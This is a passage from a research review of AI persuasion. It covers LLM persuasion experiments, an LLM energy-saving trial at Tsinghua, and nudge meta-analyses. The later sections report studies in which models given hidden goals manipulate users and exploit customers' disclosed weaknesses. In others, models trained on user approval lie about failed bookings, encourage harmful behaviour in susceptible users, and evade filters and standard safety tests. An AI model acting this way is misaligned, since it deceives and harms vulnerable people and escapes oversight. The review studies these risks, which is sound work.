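The models persuaded best when they made many factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the changes that produced more claims also tended to make the claims less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was about 13 percentage points less accurate overall than the older version.

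The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive choices they had tested would move opinion by 15.9 points and make 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average system they tested made fewer than 6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

The false claims do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Training on successful conversations made models more accurate without changing how persuasive they were. A model that has to produce many supporting facts quickly may run out of true ones. If so, a developer could check claims before sending them and lose little persuasive power. But a reward model that predicts only persuasion gives developers no incentive to do so, and neither does ECHO-MIMIC's score.

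### Better than experts, by saying more

Older models were about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies from before June 2025 and found no overall difference. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against skilled people who could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters among them had helped choose the issues and researched them in advance.

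| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations, but it did not significantly improve their results. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead and did only as well as the coached debaters.

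Slowing the AI also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well (75%), and participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when more of the claims were false. A 92-second wait for a short reply could also have made the AI less engaging, so the experiment does not fully separate the number of claims from other effects of length and speed. But slowing the AI lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points, nearly twice as much as it lowered their ratings of how well it understood them.

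This helps explain why tailoring adds so little. The AI's lead was significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups the researchers examined. If a large volume of relevant facts works on nearly everyone, there is little room to improve the message by tailoring it to a profile.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

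Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. In another of the experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI, this time instructed to explain what a donation achieves, raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. In an earlier study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), models urged people to sign real British petitions. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, that study found that information-heavy conversations were less effective at prompting political action, even though they are the best at changing opinions.

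### From the laboratory to the campaign

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part and was paid for it, but real voters can ignore a message. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Nearly all of the chatbot cost comes from reaching people, since the text costs almost nothing. Noels and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same work, that chatbots cannot yet compete with broadcast advertising because getting voters to talk to them costs too much.

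Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% replied. Tadepalli also points to the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on such uses of ChatGPT, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread.

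Some of this evidence is weak. We can learn little about conversations from the failure of an AI-generated advertisement. Polls can be wrong by four points for many reasons, and an error that size could easily hide a small effect in the other direction. The influence operations in OpenAI's first report used models that are now old, and the operations that get caught may be the clumsiest.

The reply rate is much better evidence. If a campaign texts 100,000 voters and 1.7% reply, it has 1,700 conversations. If each conversation moves opinion by 13 points, as in the laboratory, the average change across everyone texted is about 0.2 points, and most of it will fade within months. The actual average change would probably be smaller, since Tadepalli reports that only 10 to 20% of those who replied kept talking for an hour or more, and a voter who sends one angry reply has not had the kind of conversation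 that the experiments tested.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. Linch's best guess is that AI's overall ability to influence people lies between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. This ability covers far more than text conversations, including building relationships and holding the attention of a mass audience, so the estimate is consistent with AI beating debaters in text conversations.

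One answer to the sceptics is that an effect this small would not show up in national results or polls, which are far too noisy. To reliably detect a change of 0.2 percentage points in a candidate's share of the vote, a campaign would need a randomised trial with almost a million voters in each group. We should therefore expect no visible swing, whether or not chatbots persuade the few people who talk to them. The lack of a swing does rule out a large effect on the electorate as a whole, which is what most people fear.

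Another answer is that campaigns have not caught up with the technology. Linch notes that published studies lag behind the newest models and that researchers may not get the most out of a model, partly because ethics rules forbid deception. A covert experiment on Reddit that ignored such limits appears to have produced stronger results. The argument is reasonable as a forecast, but it could be used to explain away any current lack of effects. Campaigns could test it by randomly choosing which voters receive a chatbot's messages and publishing the results.

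The low reply rate may also matter less as people start conversations with chatbots on their own. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Campaigns don't control those conversations, but chatbot companies do, and they could decide which positions their models will argue for.

Tailoring might be more useful for getting people to reply than for persuading them once they do. None of these experiments tested that, because their participants had already agreed to read or talk. An extra 0.43 points on an average effect of 9.4 increases a campaign's total influence by about 5%. A tailored first message that raised the reply rate from 1.7% to 2% would increase total influence by about 18%, if the extra people who replied were as easy to persuade as the rest.

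## Tailored energy-saving messages in a Beijing dormitory trial

*LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 233 students in dormitories at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The researchers used meter readings to test whether messages about saving electricity worked, whereas studies of opinion change have to rely on what people report.

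The students first recorded how much electricity and hot shower water they used for four weeks. Then, for five weeks in December 2024 and January 2025, a chatbot on the messaging app WeChat sent each of them a weekly report. The researchers randomly divided the students into three groups of 77 or 78. One group got a link to a text report, which covered their recent usage and compared it with that of students of the same gender and level of study. Another got the same report as an image in the chat. The third got the image plus advice that a language model had written for each student.

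### From meter readings to a message

The system built each tailored message in four steps. The first summarised the student's usage. The second updated a profile containing the student's background, earlier advice, any comments on that advice, and answers to a questionnaire about conservation. The questionnaire asked about things like how confident students were that they could save energy and what they expected saving it to achieve, but it did not measure the Big Five.

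The third step produced the advice. One language model searched a library that the researchers had compiled from 3,219 public documents about saving electricity and hot water. Another, from OpenAI's o1 family, adapted the results, added its own ideas and picked the suggestions that seemed most feasible, relevant and likely to save energy. Finally, the system set each suggestion in an everyday scene and converted the likely saving into familiar terms. As a hypothetical example, a student whose showers had been getting longer might read that stopping one song earlier would save a bucket of hot water a day.

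The prompts ruled out advice that could be unsafe or unhygienic. A researcher also checked every suggestion against fixed safety criteria before the chatbot sent it, and none raised a concern. One person can check 78 messages a week but could not check the messages for a whole city. The system updated its advice as new readings and comments came in but, unlike ECHO-MIMIC, did not run a search that kept the most effective messages.

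### Results for electricity and hot water

The table shows how much less each group used than in the four weeks before the messages began.

| Group | Electricity saved | Hot water saved |
|---|---|---|
| Text report | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Image report | 16.0% | 11.5% |
| Image report with tailored advice | 32.4% | 14.1% |

These percentages also reflect the weather and anything else that changed over the winter, so only the differences between groups are evidence about the messages. Rooms in the tailored group used 0.56 kWh a day less than rooms in the text group (p = .014), about 22% below the text group's 2.58 kWh. They used 0.49 kWh a day less than rooms in the image group (p = .023).

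The hot-water result is much weaker. Students in the tailored group used 3.6 litres a day less than those in the text group (p = .087), but most of that difference was between the text and image groups, whose reports contained the same information. The tailored advice saved only one litre a day more than the image report alone (p = .63). Li and colleagues suggest that saving hot water is harder because a shorter shower is less comfortable, whereas turning off an unused light causes no discomfort.

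The electricity advantage over the text group was 8.4 percentage points in the first week and averaged 18.3 over the first two. The second week's advantage must therefore have been about 28 points, so the weekly figures vary a lot. The running average stayed close to 18.3 as the researchers added the later weeks. In a survey three months later, students reported little change in their conservation habits, but no one checked this against meter readings.

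The students looked up their own readings and typed them into the chat every day. The researchers had stopped asking for screenshots because typed values matched them in a pilot study. This could have introduced bias, because students who were getting friendly advice may have been more tempted to understate their use. The researchers excluded anyone with more than 40% of their daily entries missing or invalid, which left 169 students for electricity and 166 for hot water. The losses were similar in all three groups, and the electricity result held up when the researchers tested for selective dropout.

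The size of the electricity effect is surprising because students share their meters. Each meter serves two to four students, according to an earlier study at the same university, *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The trial enrolled at most one student per room. In a room of four, an equal share of 2.58 kWh is about 0.65 kWh, so a student acting alone would have had to give up nearly all of it to save 0.56 kWh. The participants may have switched off things the whole room uses, or persuaded their roommates to help. Chance may also explain part of the difference.

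The tailored messages cost about $8 per student in language-model fees and saved about $2 in electricity and water. The computation used at most 0.3 kWh per student, while the messages saved about 20 kWh per room. Prices for models of this quality have fallen quickly since the trial, so the cost of checking the messages may now matter more than the cost of writing them.

### Tailored advice or any advice

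The tailored group received practical advice, which the image group did not, and that advice was also meant to fit its members. A tip such as unplugging a monitor overnight could save electricity in almost any room. No group received the same good tips for everyone, so we cannot tell from the results how much of the benefit came from the fit and how much from having advice at all. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a combination and cannot say which part of it worked.

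The analysis of the messages doesn't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of giving any advice. Language about planning made up 19.2% of the content of the tailored messages and 0.4% of the others, and language about appliances made up 16.4% and 3.8%, but a generic list of tips would also have mentioned plans and appliances. In the tailored group, 69.7% opened at least one report and sent at least one reply, compared with 57 to 58% in the other groups. But a chatbot that offers any advice gives people more to reply to than one that only reports numbers.

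Two more groups would have made the trial a test of tailoring, one given the best generic tips and the other given advice written for a different student. Hackenburg and Margetts made a similar comparison when they gave some people political messages tailored to incorrect facts about them. If students saved as much electricity with advice written for someone else as with advice written for them, the profile would be unnecessary.

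Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, used a similar design to separate the effect of information from that of wording. They had 529 people choose a hotel or an instant coffee from a set of recommendations. Adding plain facts about sustainability to the explanations left choices essentially unchanged. The share of sustainable choices rose to 69% when a language model framed the same facts differently, and to 67% when it added what other people choose. Every recommendation matched the person's stated preferences, so this experiment did not test tailoring either, but it shows how extra groups can identify which part of a message works.

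The earlier survey is weak evidence that tailoring may not be essential. In it, 1,515 students saw no usage information, an example usage report, or an example report with suggestions from a language model. Intentions to save energy and water averaged 3.63, 3.79 and 3.93 out of 5, respectively, across 1,416 valid responses. The abstract describes the gain from reports with suggestions (0.30 points) as 88.6% larger than the gain from ordinary reports (0.16 points). The suggestions raised intentions even though none of the examples used the students' own data, but the researchers had told students that real messages would be customised.

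Students who saw the suggestions ranked them as the least important part of the message, and 65.6% ranked the usage statistics first. In the later trial, adding advice to those statistics coincided with the largest saving, so asking people which messages help them is a doubtful way to choose between messages.

### Which students responded

Li and colleagues used statistical models to predict how much electricity each student would save with each kind of message. The quarter of the tailored group with the largest predicted savings already viewed conservation more favourably than the rest, scoring 3.77 out of 5 compared with 3.51. They also had larger living budgets, at 2,520 yuan compared with 1,840.

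In the earlier survey, by contrast, students with tighter budgets and less interest in conservation seemed more responsive. A planner who used the survey to decide whom to contact would have chosen nearly the opposite people from one who used the trial. Both results could be right, since keen students have little room to raise their stated intentions but may get the most use out of practical advice. But the differences may not need explaining, because a quarter of the trial's tailored group is only about 14 students, and in the survey the suggestions raised intentions by an estimated 0.12 points among students on the smallest budgets and 0.10 among those on the largest.

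In the tailored group, 6.5% of students used more electricity throughout the five weeks than before, compared with 13.0% in the image group and 16.3% in the text group. These increases are weak evidence of a backlash, because people use more electricity for many reasons and the increases were least common among those who received the most advice. The plain reports might have provoked some of the increases, but the trial had no group without reports for comparison.

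### Political ideology and home energy reports

A much larger experiment in California provides better evidence on who responds. In *Energy Conservation "Nudges" and Environmentalist Ideology*, Costa and Kahn (2010) studied a utility that sent about 35,000 households regular reports comparing their electricity use with their neighbours', along with energy-saving tips. Another 49,000 households received no reports. Costa and Kahn linked the households' bills to voter registration, donations to environmental groups and payments for renewable power.

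The first version of the paper, from April 2010, became known for its finding that the comparison could backfire. Costa and Kahn wrote in the abstract that it worked with liberals but could have the opposite effect on conservatives. Legal Planet's *Appeals to Conserve Energy May Backfire with Conservatives* (2010) reported that environmentally minded Democrats cut their energy use by 3%, while Republicans without such leanings increased theirs by 1%.

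The revised version, from 2015, no longer reports an increase. The average household cut its use by 2.1%. Conservatives in conservative neighbourhoods who neither donated to environmental groups nor bought renewable power cut theirs by 1.1%. Liberals in liberal neighbourhoods who did both cut theirs by 3.6%, but they made up less than 1% of the sample. Peer and colleagues repeat the claim that such comparisons have no effect on conservative households, but it doesn't fit these figures either. Once the analysis included the neighbourhood's politics, the household's own party no longer made a significant difference.

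Costa and Kahn conclude that energy nudges need targeting. Targeting could mean sending reports only to the households that respond most, which saves postage but gives up the smaller energy savings from everyone else. It could also mean writing a different message for conservatives, but the experiment tested only one kind of report, so it can't show whether another would work better.

About 2% of households opted out of the reports, and 36% of those surveyed said they disliked the reports or were indifferent to them. Conservatives were more likely to do either, but the difference was larger for households that used more electricity than their neighbours, which were 65% more likely to opt out. These households have the most to save, and the comparison with their neighbours is most unwelcome to them.

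### Reactance and settled preferences

*Nudgeability* (de Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel, 2021) reviews studies in which researchers disclosed a nudge or explained its purpose. Disclosure did not significantly weaken the nudges, even among people high in reactance (the urge to resist when someone seems to be limiting one's freedom). However, most of these studies tested defaults, such as pre-ticked boxes, and many used hypothetical choices, so people may still resent a chatbot that writes to them every week.

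People's existing preferences mattered more. De Ridder and colleagues propose that nudges have the strongest effect on people who are undecided and a weak effect on people who firmly want or reject the option. A default that put part of a tax refund into savings had no effect on low-income people who had already planned to spend the money. A default encouraging hotel guests to reuse towels had less effect on committed environmentalists, who meant to reuse theirs anyway. By this account, someone like ECHO-MIMIC's Resistant farmer would be among the hardest to influence.

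The most committed environmentalists saved the most in the Californian results, which doesn't fit the other end of the curve. One explanation is that a household that already saves electricity can usually save a little more, while a towel is either reused or not. Another is that tips help people who have decided to act but don't know how, whereas defaults help undecided people.

Income does not identify people who are easily nudged either. Most of the studies de Ridder and colleagues found on the subject suggest that poorer or less educated people are more likely to keep a financial default. One such default led poorer households to pay more for electricity than they would have wanted. But in the dormitory trial, the models predicted larger savings for students with more money. A profile that predicts who will accept a default may therefore be poor at predicting who will follow advice.

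### The trial beside the average nudge

Researchers often use Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, to compare studies of different behaviours. The tailored group in Beijing used 0.25 standard deviations less electricity and hot water combined than the text group. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies and reported an average effect of 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. The dormitory result looks unremarkable compared with that average, particularly since the messages also contained advice.

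But published averages are too high if studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. One sign of this is that small studies report larger effects than big ones, because a small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data by combining corrections, some of which estimate how much more likely significant results are to be published, while others estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, applied the same method to 144 estimates from field studies of climate-related behaviour.

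| Studies | Average d | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| All nudges (Maier and colleagues) | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Nudges that provide information (Maier and colleagues) | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Nudges on environmental behaviour (Maier and colleagues) | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Climate-related behaviour (Hardaker and colleagues) | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Household energy use (Hardaker and colleagues) | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Across all nudges, the data fit an average effect of zero about as well as a nonzero one, so "no evidence" does not mean that nudges have been proven to fail. The evidence for a zero average is much stronger for nudges that provide information, as the dormitory reports did. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues also reanalysed the data in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (2022). Their corrected average was −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?*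 (2026).

The corrected estimate depends on the method. When Hardaker and colleagues used only the models of selective publication, they got 0.06, with inconclusive evidence. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, combined 269 meta-analyses, some of them on financial incentives, and found a corrected average of 0.06, with strong evidence that it was above zero.

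Effects also vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular nudge, as both Replication Index and the research blog Data Colada argue. Mertens and colleagues estimated from the spread of results that about 15% of nudges would backfire, reducing the behaviour they were meant to encourage. That figure relies on the uncorrected average. If the true average were close to zero and the spread equally wide, nearly half would backfire.

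Government trials avoid much of this uncertainty. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers every trial run by two large American nudge units, 126 in all, involving 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70% of the difference. For an organisation planning an ordinary nudge, 1.4 points is probably a better forecast than 8.7 or zero.

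The dormitory trial was small and used volunteers, and both features are associated with inflated results. Before correction, Hardaker and colleagues found an average effect of 0.34 in studies with fewer than 100 people per group and 0.28 in studies of volunteers. Studies with more than 500 people per group averaged 0.03. The trial's effect of 0.25 is typical of small volunteer studies and about nine times the average for large studies.

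Practical advice might work better than the nudges in those averages, but the trial is too small to show how much better. Its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the electricity saving of roughly 0.1 to 1.0 kWh a day, or 4 to 39% of the text group's use. In a trial this size, a measured difference had to be at least about 17% to be statistically significant. If the true saving were 5%, more than double what the Californian reports achieved, the trial could have detected it only by overestimating it more than threefold.

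A new trial would need about 1,300 rooms per group to detect a 5% saving reliably, and preferably meters that report automatically. Comparing tailored advice with generic advice would take even more rooms, because the difference between them is probably smaller than the effect of giving advice at all.

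## Systems that exploit the people most easily swayed

The students in the Beijing trial knew what the chatbot was for, and saving electricity did them no harm. A company could give a similar system a goal that its users don't know about and wouldn't choose. Researchers have tested models that developers instructed to pursue such a goal, and have also tested whether training that rewards a model for people's approval can teach it to exploit them without any such instruction.

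### Advisers with a hidden goal

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people asked GPT-4o for advice about either purchases or emotional problems. Each person considered three imaginary situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or falling out with a close friend, and rated four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns. One option suited the situation best and the other three were harmful. The harmful purchases were a probable scam, a product over budget, and a cheap product that needed an expensive subscription.

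The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three advisers. They instructed the neutral adviser to help the person. They gave the manipulative adviser a hidden goal of steering the person towards one of the harmful options, and told it to consider the person's beliefs, emotions and weaknesses. The third adviser had the same goal and instructions, plus a list of manipulation strategies from psychology, such as guilt and false urgency.

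| Adviser | Moved to a harmful option (purchases) | Moved to a harmful option (emotional problems) | Moved to the best option (purchases) | Moved to the best option (emotional problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 31.7% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 42.3% | 5.3% | 11.7% |
| Manipulative, with strategies | 59.6% | 41.5% | 4.4% | 13.0% |

The abstract gives different figures for purchases, 62.3% with the manipulative adviser and 35.8% with the neutral one, but the gap is large either way. The journal version, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports that a hidden objective raised the odds of choosing the inferior option five- to eightfold.

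The list of strategies did not increase the shift towards harmful options, but it may have made the manipulation easier to notice. Among people asking about purchases, 29% of those whose manipulative adviser had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those whose manipulative adviser lacked it. Even so, more than three-quarters of the people with either manipulative adviser called it helpful.

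These shifts are probably larger than they would be in real life. Participants chose among unbranded products for an imaginary customer, with no money at stake and no other source of advice. But Sabour and colleagues excluded people with physical or mental health conditions for ethical reasons, so some of the people such an adviser might harm most did not take part.

All three advisers had the participant's Big Five scores, so the experiment can't show whether knowing someone's personality made manipulation easier. It offers only weak evidence about who was most easily swayed. People with low self-esteem made more harmful purchases (p = .03), and unemployed people and those who trusted AI more may have done so too (p = .08 and .09). With this many traits in the analysis, one or two such results could easily arise by chance.

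Susceptibility may also depend more on the situation than on the person. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects, some of which were still present a week later. It also suggests that vulnerability is not necessarily fixed. If so, a personality profile would be a poor guide to who is vulnerable today. Someone who has just lost a job may be much easier to exploit than they were a month ago, even if their Big Five scores are the same.

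### Whether manipulative tactics work

Google DeepMind ran a much larger test. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which was secretly arguing for one side. In one condition, the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics. In another, it had the goal but no such instructions, and was told not to deceive anyone. A third group read information cards that also favoured one side.

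The researchers looked for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. In the policy conversations, the model used at least one in 30.3% of its replies when it was instructed to manipulate, and still did so in 8.8% when it was given only the goal.

But the extra tactics often made no difference. In the policy studies, both versions of the model did better than the cards on three of four measures, and neither did significantly better than the other. The instruction to manipulate did make people in the investment studies more confident in a view they already leaned towards, and it changed more minds about supplements. Overall, the model was most effective on investments and least effective on health.

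Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while disparaging other people was associated with more. These correlations don't show which tactics work, since a model may appeal to fear only when somebody is already resisting. The comparison with cards also mixes manipulation with ordinary persuasion, because a model, unlike a card, can answer questions. Akbulut and colleagues leave the study of personalised exploitation of vulnerable people to future work.

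Both experiments suggest that banning particular tactics would prevent only part of the harm. An adviser that pursues the wrong goal can sound reasonable and still do damage by choosing which facts to mention.

### Assistants that use what customers disclose

Jiang and colleagues tested whether models target a weakness that a customer has just revealed. They had 15 models act as a company's chat assistant in 540 everyday situations. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended when it had no goal, then told it to promote the other one. In one example, an airline customer very short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. With no goal, the assistant recommends the refund every time. When told to promote the voucher, it gives the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

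The nine open-source models pushed the option they normally didn't recommend in 13.9% of replies without a goal and 54.1% with one. To measure targeting, the researchers counted replies that used the customer's situation as a reason to accept or as pressure. They compared customers who disclosed a weakness with otherwise identical customers who said the opposite, for example that money was not an issue. The goal increased such replies by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those who weren't, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. Customers who said they had nobody to talk to were no more likely to be targeted, and those who knew little about the subject were less likely to be.

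Twelve of the 15 models exploited distress or money trouble in this way, and some recent models did so more than older ones. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the two effects were 19.4 and 21.6 points. But GPT-6.1 Sol pushed the company's option in at most about 2% of replies, whatever its instructions. GPT-5.4 mini exploited customers less when they were short of money, and advised one of them not to buy the seat selection it was instructed to sell. So developers can apparently prevent most of this behaviour.

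The study measured the assistants' replies, with no real customers, so it doesn't show how many people would have taken the voucher.

### Learning whom to exploit

In all these experiments, someone gave the model a harmful goal. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead trained models to win users' approval, as a company might by using a chatbot's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Other language models simulated the users. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model further, using the sixteenth of conversations that users rated highest as good examples and the sixteenth they rated lowest as bad ones.

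The main model was Llama 3 8B, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Within a few rounds, it was exploiting flaws in the feedback. When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and rated the lie more highly. As a therapy chatbot, it encouraged gambling, drug use and other harmful behaviour in users who wanted permission.

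In those first tests, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. The chatbot had notes describing these users as gullible or dependent on its advice, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

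The experiment shows that a model can learn during training to find users who reward harmful replies, if such users exist and the model has a way to recognise them. The researchers decided in advance that susceptible users would reward these replies, so the experiment can't show how many real people would.

### Why a small group is enough

Suppose, with invented numbers, that all users rate a good reply 6 out of 10. A harmful reply that tells people what they want to hear gets 9 from susceptible users and 1 from everyone else. If 2% of users are susceptible, the average ratings are:

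| Behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Good replies to everyone | 6.00 |
| Harmful replies to everyone | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.16 |
| Harmful replies to susceptible users only | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 6 = 6.06 |

A model that can tell which people are easily swayed gains by exploiting them, however few they are, because its replies to everyone else stay the same. Their number affects only how much the model gains.

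Even a gain of 0.06 could influence training, because the method used by Williams and colleagues learns from the highest-rated conversations, not from the average. If 2% of users give the highest ratings, their conversations could make up almost a third of the top sixteenth.

In practice, a model has to predict which users are susceptible. The formula for when profiling pays in advertising applies here too, with a gain of 3 points for a correct prediction and a loss of 5 for a wrong one. A harmful reply therefore gains points on average only if the chance that the user is susceptible is above 5/8, or 62.5%. When susceptible users are rare, the model needs a very reliable sign to reach that threshold. If, for example, 90% of susceptible users show a sign and susceptible users make up 2% of the population, no more than about 1.1% of other users can show it too. If susceptible users make up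 half of the population, up to 54% of the others can.

The notes in the 2% experiment were much more informative than a real personality profile would be. In another version, half of the users were susceptible, and both groups started with identical messages and notes. The model could therefore tell them apart only by how they replied. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. Williams and colleagues expect these figures to change with the share of susceptible users, as the formula implies. A real chatbot may not need a profile if users disclose their weaknesses, as the customers in the sales experiment did.

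### Why averages hide the harm

In the example, the system exploits susceptible users by giving every one of them harmful advice, and this raises the average rating from 6.00 to 6.06. A company would probably welcome the higher rating as a small improvement. Only 2% of conversations are harmful, so an inspector who reads 100 at random will find two on average and has about a 13% chance of finding none.

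Standard safety tests also missed the problem. On tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as before training. Those tests don't include the notes about users that trigger the harmful behaviour.

Reporting results separately for different groups would help only if the company chose the right groups. In another version of the experiment, the notes contained no hint that anyone was gullible. Susceptible users liked red, and the others liked blue. The model learned to exploit the users who liked red faster than it had learned to exploit those described as gullible. The researchers suggest that calling a user gullible may at first make a safety-trained model more careful. A company that compared users by age or income would have missed the exploitation.

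### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a company that relied on those tests would have been more confident in a model that was still harmful.

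They also had GPT-4o mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before the model learned from them. They tried four versions of this filter, including one that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version worked reliably. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the obvious harm, yet the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that got through. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the trip. The filter often missed this, although it was shown the error and told that hiding errors was deceptive.

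Having the model write out its reasoning before answering didn't help either. The reasoning almost never concluded that the model should refuse, and it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

Safety training and filtering both left the reward unchanged, so the model was still rewarded for any harmful reply that got past them. ECHO-MIMIC's fitness score has a similar weakness because it includes no measure of the farmer's welfare. A more direct remedy would be to stop rewarding replies that users approve of but that harm them. That requires an independent measure of whether the user is better off, which is much harder to collect than a thumbs-up.

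These experiments used small models that are now old, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The researchers expect better training methods to make the problem worse, because they are better at finding whatever earns a reward. Newer models may resist more, as GPT-6.1 Sol did when given a sales goal, but that test gave the model instructions rather than training it.

Checking finished conversations has limits too. Jiang and colleagues trained programs to detect sales replies that exploited a customer's situation. The best program was right 83% of the time when given both the customer's message and the reply. It missed exploitative replies to vulnerable customers more often than those to other customers, possibly because sympathetic and exploitative replies mention the same troubles. Programs trained on open sales talk did little better than chance at detecting whether a company had given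 the assistant a goal it was instructed to hide.

### Competing for approval

A system can become less honest even when it sends everyone the same message. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, and 20 personas played by GPT-4o mini chose between them. The model then learned from the version most of them preferred. A second method also trained it to predict the personas' comments.

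The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and that a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. But the two sales figures come from different training methods, and the election figures come from two different models. Each row of the next table comes from a single training run using the second method. The table shows how often the trained model beat the untrained one, where 50% would be a tie, and how many messages misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

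| Task and model | Comparisons won | False or misleading before | False or misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Dishonesty rose in five of the six runs, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. One sales pitch invented a silicone case, and one post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The increase was substantial for Qwen on social media but small in the sales runs, where Llama went from about 23 misleading pitches to 27 across 1,024 products. El and Zou repeated the experiments with personas based on demographics instead of life stories. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric increased again, but election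 disinformation did not change on average.

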